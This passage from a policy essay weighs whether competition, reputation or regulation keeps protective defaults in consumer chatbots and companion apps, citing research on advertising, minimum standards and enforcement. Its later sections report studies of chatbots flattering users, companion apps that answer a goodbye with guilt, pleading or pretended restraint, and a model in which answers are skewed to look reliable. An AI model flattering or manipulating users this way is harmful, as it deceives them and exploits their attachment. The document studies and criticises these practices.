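The proofs rely on the fact that any company could make its AI as helpful as one that fully shared Alice's interests. In equilibrium, no company would gain by doing this, so it wouldn't serve the weighted mix of their interests any better either. Since the mix nearly matches Alice's interests, she cannot be much worse off than she would be with a fully aligned AI. The gap *ε* counts twice because the proof compares two outcomes, and the mix can differ from Alice's interests by up to *ε* in each.

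Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by rewording a single prompt to create 100 AI personas, which then judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Measured against the answers to the original prompt, the best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single persona. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 71%, but a plain average of the personas did worse than the best single persona, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets, adding a second AI usually produced a significant gain for the user.

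Rewording a prompt produces scattered errors, however, while companies that sell advertising have similar reasons to keep people talking. Combining the companies' interests doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose someone using a companion app at midnight can keep chatting, which is worth 0.4 to them, or go to bed, which is worth 0.6. Every company values chatting 0.3 more than the user does, so it prefers chatting (0.7) to bed (0.6). Chatting also scores higher in any weighted mix of these identical interests, however many companies compete. The smallest possible *ε* is 0.15, so the theorems guarantee the user only 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. This gives the user no protection, since even the worse choice is worth 0.4.

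Companies care most about time spent on their own app, and that part of the bias shrinks with competition. If each company adds 0.3 only for chatting on its own app, the average across two companies adds 0.15 for chatting on either one, and the average across ten adds only 0.03. A company that also values the user's sleep would rather see them in bed than on a rival's app, but one that cares only about its own engagement gains nothing by sending anyone to bed. These calculations apply the condition to a case that Collina and colleagues do not discuss.

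The theorems also assume a highly capable user. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that Alice must draw correct conclusions from what the AIs tell her and use them optimally. To pick the best single AI, she has to work out how well each would serve her across all the situations she might face. An employer could approximate this with a trial period before signing a contract. A person choosing a companion app would need to foresee how months of conversation would affect their sleep, friendships and judgement, which hardly anyone can do alone.

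### Making hidden quality visible

A third party can test products and publish the results. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that their revenue came to depend more on hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain this fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner to compete.

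Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, later challenged both the practice of grading and the evidence for it. His *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) showed that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which left customers little to compare, and that a New York restaurant's score did little to predict its score at the next inspection. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the Los Angeles result and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

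Their work undermines the claim that restaurant grades made people healthier, but it doesn't rule out an effect on where people eat. Higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, because inspectors may hesitate to give a restaurant a score just below an A.

Crash tests measure harm more directly. The US government has published results for new cars since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, runs its own tests. Two of its researchers, Teoh and Lund, estimated in 2011 that drivers of cars with the institute's top rating for side impacts were about 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Carmakers have redesigned cars to do well in such tests, sometimes focusing too narrowly on the exact crash tested. In 2016 the institute ran a frontal crash test on the passenger's side of seven small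 SUVs that had earned its top rating in the same test on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

A rating of chatbots would reflect real differences, as the attacks by Steel and colleagues showed. But unlike a car, a chatbot can be changed overnight after it is tested, so its grade may soon be out of date. Companies could also train a model to do well on a known set of test questions while neglecting everything else, much as carmakers strengthened one side of the car. Emotional dependence is even harder to grade, because it develops over months and affects some users much more than others. A credible rating would need repeated, unannounced tests on ordinary consumer accounts, including long conversations, and a scale on which not every chatbot gets the top grade.

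Some ratings already exist. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for parents, has tested ChatGPT for Teens. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades whole companies, mostly on how they manage severe risks, so it gives little guidance on consumer defaults. Its best grade in July 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic. There is no good evidence yet that either organisation's ratings have changed which chatbots people use. The ratings may have more influence on schools and employers, which choose for many people at once and have more reason to read a report first.

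### The contest over advertising

Users can see advertising far more easily than most defaults, so it is a favourable test of whether they reward restraint. Competition at first delayed advertising in ChatGPT. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed its advertising plans so that staff could focus on improving the product, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). Altman had once called advertisements a "last resort", according to DesignRush, but OpenAI announced them in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February.

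Anthropic responded by promising to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that even advertisements kept separate from Claude's answers would give it a reason to maximise engagement, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic did not rule out revisiting the decision, but said it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it needed to do so. It then spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl commercials with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, this spending makes the promise more credible, because breaking it would waste much of the money.

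Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who cannot pay for a subscription. Business Today reports that he also said OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way the commercials depicted. In its advertising test, OpenAI labels advertisements, separates them from the answers, keeps them away from topics such as mental health, and does not show them to users it believes are under 18. Users of the free version can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

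Users can see the advertisements, but they cannot see whether OpenAI keeps its promise that advertising never influences the answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that people without access to the training data or methods cannot check whether a reply subtly favours a product. The contest therefore tests only how users react to the advertisements, because any bias in the answers would be hidden from them.

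Claude gained users after its Super Bowl ad. Ariel (2026) estimates in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* that its daily downloads rose from about 62,000 to a peak of 225,000 nine days after the game. In the week of the Super Bowl, Claude's downloads were 211% above their mid-January level, while ChatGPT's were down 2% and Gemini's were down 12%. Figures from the bank BNP Paribas, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*, show that daily users rose 11% for Claude, 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini after the game. ChatGPT is so much larger that its 2.7% increase probably represented more people than Claude's 11%.

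It is unclear how much of Claude's growth came from the promise. About 125 million Americans watched the game, and many of them may simply have learned that Claude existed. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same week. ChatGPT had also been losing ground before any advertisements appeared. Fortune reported that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.6% in December 2025 while traffic to Gemini's grew by 28%.

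There is little sign that advertisements drove people away from ChatGPT. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 83% of 409 polled users of such services said they would keep using free versions with advertisements. Even if all the others left, *s* would be 0.17, well below the 0.3 needed in the invented game. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it did not publish the measurements and had an interest in reassuring advertisers. It then extended the test to other countries. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May. Only about 17% of its daily users were seeing advertisements at that point, according to an estimate in Particle News' *ChatGPT loses majority share as Gemini and Claude close in* (2026), so the early figures are weak evidence of how people would react if advertisements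 were shown more widely.

A decision unrelated to consumer protection caused a much stronger reaction. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, ChatGPT's uninstalls in the United States peaked in mid-March at about 200% above their average. Anthropic had declined a partnership with the department, and many of those who left ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Users can evidently punish a company quickly when its decision is in the news and they can understand it without a test. A gradual change in how much a chatbot flatters people is unlikely to get that kind of coverage.

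Some of the newcomers seem to have stayed. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using it, fell 20 percentage points to 36%, compared with 25% for ChatGPT. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reports that by September many consumers had settled into routines with a preferred chatbot. Such habits give a company more future income to protect, but they also make users less likely to leave if the company weakens a default.

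## The case that market rules decide the outcome

Because users can easily miss a gradual change in a default, some people expect that neither competition nor reputation will determine whether protective defaults survive. They argue that companies compete in whatever ways the rules leave profitable. If a law, a court or an app store makes a harmful design unprofitable, companies will compete on something else. On this view, the outcome depends on who sets a minimum level of protection and whether it binds every company that users could switch to.

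Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) applies this reasoning to companion apps. A company that builds a safer, less addictive app loses users to rivals that don't, so Brookings recommends "setting a floor for every competitor". Regulators would approve new apps before release and could recall those already on the market. Most recalls of products such as cars and drugs are voluntary, but Brookings argues that the power to order one pushes companies to test more carefully.

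Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety practices. It warned that without the bill, competition could increasingly tempt these companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. SB 53 deals with public safety and has little to do with consumer defaults, but the competitive problem is the same.

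### How a minimum standard can help buyers

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, studied minimum standards in markets where sellers know how good their service is but buyers don't. Buyers will pay only a price that reflects average quality, which is too low to keep the best sellers in business. When those sellers leave, average quality falls and more sellers leave.

Suppose three companion apps are worth $2, $6 and $10 a month to a user, after allowing for any harm, and cost $1, $5 and $7 to run. Users can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value of $6. The best app can't cover its costs and closes. The average falls to $4, so the middle app closes too, and only the worst survives. If a regulator bans apps worth less than $6, users will pay $8 for either of the other two, which covers the costs of both. Counting one user per app, the total gain (value minus cost) rises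 from $1 to $4. A stricter minimum of $10 would leave only the best app and reduce the gain to $3.

Even the better of these minimums bans a cheap app that some users would choose if they knew what they were getting. Shapiro modelled a similar market in 1983 and found that the best standards generally exclude some products that people want. With reliable labels, all three apps could stay on the market and the total gain would be $5. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably work better than licensing.

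In Leland's model, a minimum quality standard helps most when buyers care strongly about quality, keep buying when prices rise, and can get better quality at little extra cost. Protective defaults don't clearly meet the last condition, because a less flattering tone may be cheap to build but greatly reduce engagement. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, re-examined the model and concluded that hidden quality alone doesn't justify a minimum standard.

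In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), Ronnen found larger benefits in a market where companies compete on both quality and price. A standard forces the maker of the worse product to improve it, which makes the two products more alike and intensifies price competition. The maker of the better product then improves it too, to stay distinct. Prices still fall relative to quality, and all buyers gain.

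*Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* (Chen and Serfes, 2011) gives formulas for a market of this kind, which the following example uses. If the worse product starts with a quality of 10, the better one has a quality of about 53. A minimum standard of 18 leads the company selling the better product to raise its quality to 54, and the price per unit of quality falls by about 14% for both products. If people's interest in quality ranges evenly from zero upwards, the share who buy neither product falls from 21% to 18%. However, the company selling the worse product loses about two-thirds of its profit, and a standard of 20 would eliminate the rest. If that company left the market, its rival would have a monopoly, and buyers could be worse off than with no standard.

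The benefits of a minimum quality standard also depend on how companies compete. Valletti (2000) found in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* that a mild standard reduces total welfare when companies compete on quantity instead of price. Neither kind of competition describes free chatbots well.

A standard can also protect incumbents from new competitors, especially when compliance costs a small company as much as a large one. If age assurance and audits cost $2 million a year, a company with a billion users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while a new app with 100,000 users pays $20. According to *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, a standard may also discourage new companies from entering because it makes products more alike and so increases price competition. If every existing app already met the standard, these barriers would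 keep rivals out without protecting any more users.

### Which company to regulate

When one company trains a model and another builds an app on it, lawmakers also have to decide which of them must meet the minimum standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule applying only to app makers can make the product less safe.

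In their example, a model company and an app maker split revenue equally, and revenue equals the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the app maker to bring the product to 0.49, the model company can stop investing, because the app maker will supply the whole 0.49 to stay in business. The model company's profit then rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the app maker's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

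A law that requires a safety level of 0.5 from the model company and 1 from the finished app works much better. Each company adds 0.5, safety doubles, and both profits rise to 0.25. The law lets each company trust the other to do its part, which a voluntary agreement couldn't do, because once the model company had added its 0.5, the app maker would earn more by adding only 0.25.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing app makers, uses different cost assumptions and finds no such backfiring. A minimum safety standard for either the AI model or the finished app never lowers safety, although a strict one reduces profits and could drive the AI model's developer out of the market. Competition also generally leads app makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits. But Tsoy assumes app makers bear costs when their products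 cause accidents, and Laufer and colleagues assume safer products earn more. Neither assumption holds for a default that users dislike and whose absence costs the company nothing. Both papers also assume safety standards are perfectly enforced.

### What happens when enforcement is weak

Suppose that in the two-company game, a company that drops its default faces an expected penalty of *p*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

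| | B keeps the default | B drops the default |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the default** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 − *p* |
| **A drops the default** | 13 − *p*, 6 | 8 − *p*, 8 − *p* |

The penalty works like the loss of users in the earlier version of the game. If *p* is below 2, both companies drop the default, and if it is above 3, both keep it. Between 2 and 3, one company drops the default and the other keeps it. At 2.5, for example, the company that drops the default earns 10.5 after the penalty. Its rival earns 6 by keeping the default and would earn 5.5 by dropping it too.

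Weak enforcement can therefore split a market into protected and unprotected products. A regulator might find that half the companies comply, even though most users have moved to the other half. Companies may also expect different penalties. If A expects to pay 4 and B, a foreign company, expects to pay nothing, A keeps the default and earns 6, while B drops it and earns 13.

Adult websites in the United States have split in a similar way. Since 2023, 25 states have required them to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub blocked all visitors from most of these states, while its rivals XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) tracked browsing in a panel of about 550,000 internet users. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were already on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued on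 restricted sites through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Ten moved to sites that ignored the laws, and only 10 ended. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for its noncompliant rival had risen by 48%.

Pornhub's owner is Canadian and the owner of XVideos and XNXX is Czech, so foreign ownership alone doesn't explain why only Pornhub restricted access. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub had more to fear from another scandal because it was better known. Their panel included only adults, so it can't show how well the laws protected children. Pornhub also withdrew its whole product from these states, which gives people a much stronger reason to leave than a break reminder would.

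Dutch gambling rules are closer to a protective default. Since October 2024, players who want a monthly deposit limit above €350 have had to contact the gambling company. The regulator also expects companies to block further deposits once a player's net deposits pass €700 in a month, unless the player can afford more. Both thresholds are lower for young adults. The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) reports that the share of accounts losing more than €1,000 a month fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. Average monthly losses fell from €116 to €81 per account, although players typically have more than one account and may have spread their losses across them.

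Some gambling apparently moved to illegal sites. Searches for them rose 23%, and SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026) reports that licensed companies' share of gambling revenue fell from 56% at the start of 2025 to 53% in the second half. A higher gambling tax took effect in January 2025, so the deposit rules may not be the only cause. Most players still used legal sites, but the people who lose the most have the most reason to avoid the limits. If attached users of companion apps behave the same way, a rule could protect most people but not those at greatest risk.

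### What a rule needs in order to last

A rule has to cover close substitutes. One that applies only to products sold as companion apps would miss general-purpose chatbots, to which people can form the same attachment. But a definition broad enough to include both may also cover a chatbot that only answers questions about train times.

Regulators also have to detect when a company weakens a protection without removing it. A company can keep a break reminder but make it smaller, or train its chatbot to flatter people slightly more each month. Nursing home inspectors face a similar problem because they see the care only during a yearly visit. Chen and Serfes report that a third of California's nursing homes still didn't meet the state's minimum staffing levels three years after it set them.

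Imprecise inspections can widen the quality gap between good and bad companies. In Chen and Serfes's model, the regulator measures quality with some error and fines companies that appear to fall short. Raising an already strict standard has little effect on a company far below it, which would probably have failed anyway. A company close to the standard has more reason to improve, because a small improvement noticeably reduces its chance of a fine. Measurement is at an earlier stage for chatbots, and JCOTS treats the obstacles to learning about their risks and harms as a policy concern in itself.

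To deter a company from dropping the default, the expected penalty must exceed what the company gains by dropping it, which is 3 in the game. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to be above 30, or three times what a company earns when both keep the default. A company that can't pay such a fine is deterred less by it. A recall takes away all the income from the product, so a one-in-four chance of one would reduce the expected earnings of the only company to drop the default from 13 to 9.75, which is less than the 10 it would earn by keeping it.

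Finally, the rule must reach small and foreign companies. A small companion app can harm its users as easily as a large one, and the New York emissions tests suggest that competition increases leniency most among new businesses. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups, but that exemption makes sense if only large companies can build the most dangerous models, which is not true of companion apps. If a regulator can't reach a foreign company directly, it may have to act through an app store or another business that the company depends on.

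### Objections to minimum rules

A rule can lock in a poor design. If a law requires an hourly reminder and users learn to dismiss it, companies still have to show it and have little reason to develop something better. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that children need effective chatbot rules but says legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, including age verification. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (2018) argues on theoretical grounds that when innovation is uncertain, a standard improves the worse product but can make the better one worse. Lawmakers could set a target for reducing harm and leave the design to companies, but regulators would then need to measure the harm.

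A legal minimum can also become the most that companies provide. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* describes a market in which the higher-quality company responds to a standard by lowering its quality, so average quality may fall. In Ronnen's model, that company raises its quality instead. When protections are hidden, a company gets little credit for exceeding the minimum and may cite its compliance to defend doing no more. This is a good argument against a low minimum, but it is weaker where companies would otherwise provide no protection at all.

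Companies may also influence the rules that govern them. Leland found that an industry that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high, which restricts supply. Large AI companies could benefit from strict rules for newcomers and exemptions for themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. But a rule isn't necessarily bad because a company supports it. In Laufer and colleagues' example, both companies have good reason to want the stronger law, which also makes the product safer.

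### Where the three views differ

The disagreement between the three views comes down largely to four questions of fact:

- Do users prefer protective products? If enough of them do and can recognise one, dropping a default loses customers and companies need little regulation. If users prefer flattery, a company that protects them needs a rule that also binds its rivals.
- Do protective defaults hold? If most people switch a protection off, requiring every company to offer it will achieve little. If most leave it on, the company's choice of default matters a great deal.
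- What have companies done under competitive pressure? Protections that disappeared as rivals gained ground would support the first view, and costly protections that companies kept voluntarily would support the second. If companies mostly changed course after lawsuits or new laws, the third view is stronger.
- Which rule-maker can enforce a minimum? Industry bodies, app stores, courts and legislatures differ in what they can detect, whom they can reach and how much they can make a violation cost. If none of them can push the expected penalty above the gain from dropping a default, the market will end up split or unprotected even with a rule in place.

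## Whether users prefer protective AI

The two-company game assumed that dropping a protective default attracts users. If users prefer the protected version, no rule is needed to keep it. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, because researchers can change how much a chatbot agrees with people without changing its other behavior.

### Three measures of preference

Researchers can measure users' preferences by asking them to rate a chatbot right after a conversation, tracking whether they keep using it, or asking for their considered judgement once they know how it has affected them. These methods can give different results. For example, someone who complains to a chatbot about a friend might give its sympathetic reply the highest rating and return the next evening, but regret a year later that it never suggested apologising.

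Companies can collect ratings and usage figures within days, but users' considered judgement takes much longer to obtain, and few experiments have measured it. People's general statements about what they want are a poor substitute. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI, but the paper's own experiments show that people can dislike a more truthful chatbot when they talk to one.

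### More flattery than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that users don't want ever more flattery. About 1,500 American adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version was the same except for an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

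The baseline was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. For the other version the figure was 77%. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on that choice for 1% of participants, so it carried small stakes. Half the chats used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half its newer GPT-5.2, which gives a second comparison:

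| Measure | Average | Effect of added sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Added sycophancy lowered all three, although the evidence for the last is weak (*p* < 0.10). The effects are also tiny, and the choice of model mattered about three times as much. Losing 1.5% of users would not deter a company in the two-company game. But making its chatbot more flattering would apparently gain it nothing either, so dropping the default would earn it a profit of about 10 instead of 13.

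To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the tasks' 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 74% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. They found no significant trend since 2024. The comparison is better evidence about models than about the apps people use, because they tested first replies under their own instructions, while a consumer app adds its company's hidden instructions and may remember earlier conversations.

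The baseline chatbot's advice also helped by bringing the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and by making answers more accurate where a correct one existed. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that the advice would drive people further apart. Added sycophancy removed most of this convergence, so participants who rated that version slightly less useful were right. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it.

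These tasks provide little evidence about companionship or distress. Each chat lasted at most four minutes and concerned a problem the researchers had set, and participants could earn a bonus for staying on topic. Four minutes is too short to become attached to a chatbot, and dividing $3 with a stranger gives people little reason to seek comfort. A person in distress may value reassurance far more than an investor does, and may be less able to discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity.

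### Less flattery than usual

People reacted differently when the subject was their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict in their lives.

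Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. In the live chats, sycophancy led people to rate themselves 25% more in the right and made them 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so many of them apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

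The other chatbot, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so they were comparing roughly normal flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared normal flattery with extra flattery. Both results make sense if users' approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots and then levels off.

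Naveed and Fain found roughly this pattern when they tested four versions of one model. The objective version put accuracy first, the baseline had no special instructions, one version was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others each got feedback from one on emails they had written.

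Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline, even though it was instructed to remain respectful. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline, but with only about 50 people per version in each experiment, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so people who used the objective one did not get a better email in return for a less pleasant conversation.

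In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The neutral chatbot's replies went through a second step that removed validating language. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

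The remaining 45% wanted something else, which leaves room for less flattering products. However, preferring a different style in a three-way test does not mean a user would leave an app over it, so this figure is not an estimate of *s*, the share of users who notice a change and leave.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, and those who used the sycophantic one consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

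The high ratings therefore lasted beyond a first impression, but the chatbot also had a small negative effect on participants' satisfaction with other people, which ratings of the chatbot would not capture. It is less clear whether flattery keeps people coming back. About 84% of chatbot users completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three styles, but Ibrahim and colleagues were paying them to do so. Participants also did not reassess the chatbot in light of its effect on their satisfaction with other people, so their considered judgement is unknown.

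Strong flattery is easy to notice. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones, a very large difference. A sharp increase in a chatbot's flattery would therefore probably attract attention, but leaving it at its present level would not.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

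Usage can be as misleading as ratings about what users prefer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. A protective chatbot says goodbye in return, but many apps try to keep the user from leaving with guilt, neediness or a hint of something left unsaid.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages and said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers judged the app's reply.

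| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The others make money from some mix of advertising, subscriptions and extra features. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI and similar apps, which may also explain some of the variation. Still, the manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, so it was these apps' default behavior and did not depend on a long relationship.

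De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or continue chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
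| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 seconds | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer, but not because they enjoyed it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook made participants more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying just to be polite. A company that measured only time spent would count these longer conversations as a success.

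The second experiment comes closer to measuring considered judgement because its participants could assess the exchange as readers, though they had no attachment to the companion. They strongly disliked pleading and restraint, so a company that uses these tactics risks losing customers, as the reputation argument predicts. The curiosity hook held people longest, and although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, it did not significantly increase intention to quit. Competition therefore strongly encourages companies to use that hook and keep it.

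### How sycophancy can pay when users don't reward it

A company might profit from sycophancy even if it earned nothing from agreement itself. In Cheng and Reshidi (2026), *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a company wants users to believe that its chatbot is as reliable on their question as on the tasks it advertises. Users judge this reliability from the chatbot's answer, and sometimes they check the answer, which reveals the truth. The company decides in advance how the chatbot will turn evidence into answers.

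An honest chatbot combines the user's existing belief with its own evidence. If *μ* is what the user expects and *s* is what the evidence points to, the honest answer is:

*m = μ + β(s − μ)*

Here *β* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how reliable the chatbot is on that topic. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $20,000 and the evidence points to $30,000. A chatbot with the advertised *β* of 0.8 would answer $28,000. If its true *β* for renovations is only 0.2, the honest answer is $22,000. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's belief than the honest answer is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

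If the user never checks the chatbot's answers, the company has a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from what the user expects. Reliable chatbots differ more from users' expectations than unreliable ones do, so a cautious answer suggests that the chatbot is unreliable. With the figures above, the company does best by doubling every difference and answering $24,000. If the user checks every answer, exaggerating is riskier, but the company still does best by exaggerating somewhat, with an answer of about $22,760.

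Real users may be more likely to check an answer that surprises them. A check lowers the user's confidence in the less reliable chatbot on average, even when it answered honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In the renovation example, the average drop is 0.81 on the model's logarithmic scale, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 31%. Suppose the user checks an answer of $22,000 half the time but an answer of $21,000 only a tenth of the time. Giving the lower answer, which is closer to the user's belief, then cuts the expected drop from about 0.40 to 0.08, plus a little for the extra error.

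The company must weigh this saving against the risk that cautious answers will make the chatbot look unreliable. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if the chance of an answer being checked rises steeply enough with how surprising it is, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. They also prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy. An independent tester who checked expected and surprising answers equally often would remove this motive for sycophancy, but the company would then have a reason to exaggerate.

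The model makes the strong assumption that users know the company's policy and draw correct conclusions from every answer. It also suits factual questions better than companionship, where users can seldom check whether reassurance was justified. Cheng and Reshidi present the model as an addition to the usual explanation for sycophancy, that training rewards agreement. They cite OpenAI, which withdrew a sycophantic update and partly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model is a reason for caution about Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because even if users don't want more flattery, companies may have another motive to supply it.

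### Which protections users welcome

People seem to welcome less flattery when they want help with a task. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Many users found its opening compliments irritating, and some wrote instructions to stop them. A company would probably lose little by removing them. Most people would also be glad if chatbots stopped pleading with them or pretending to restrain them when they say goodbye. But they would hardly notice if a company removed the curiosity hook, so the company would lose usage and get little credit.

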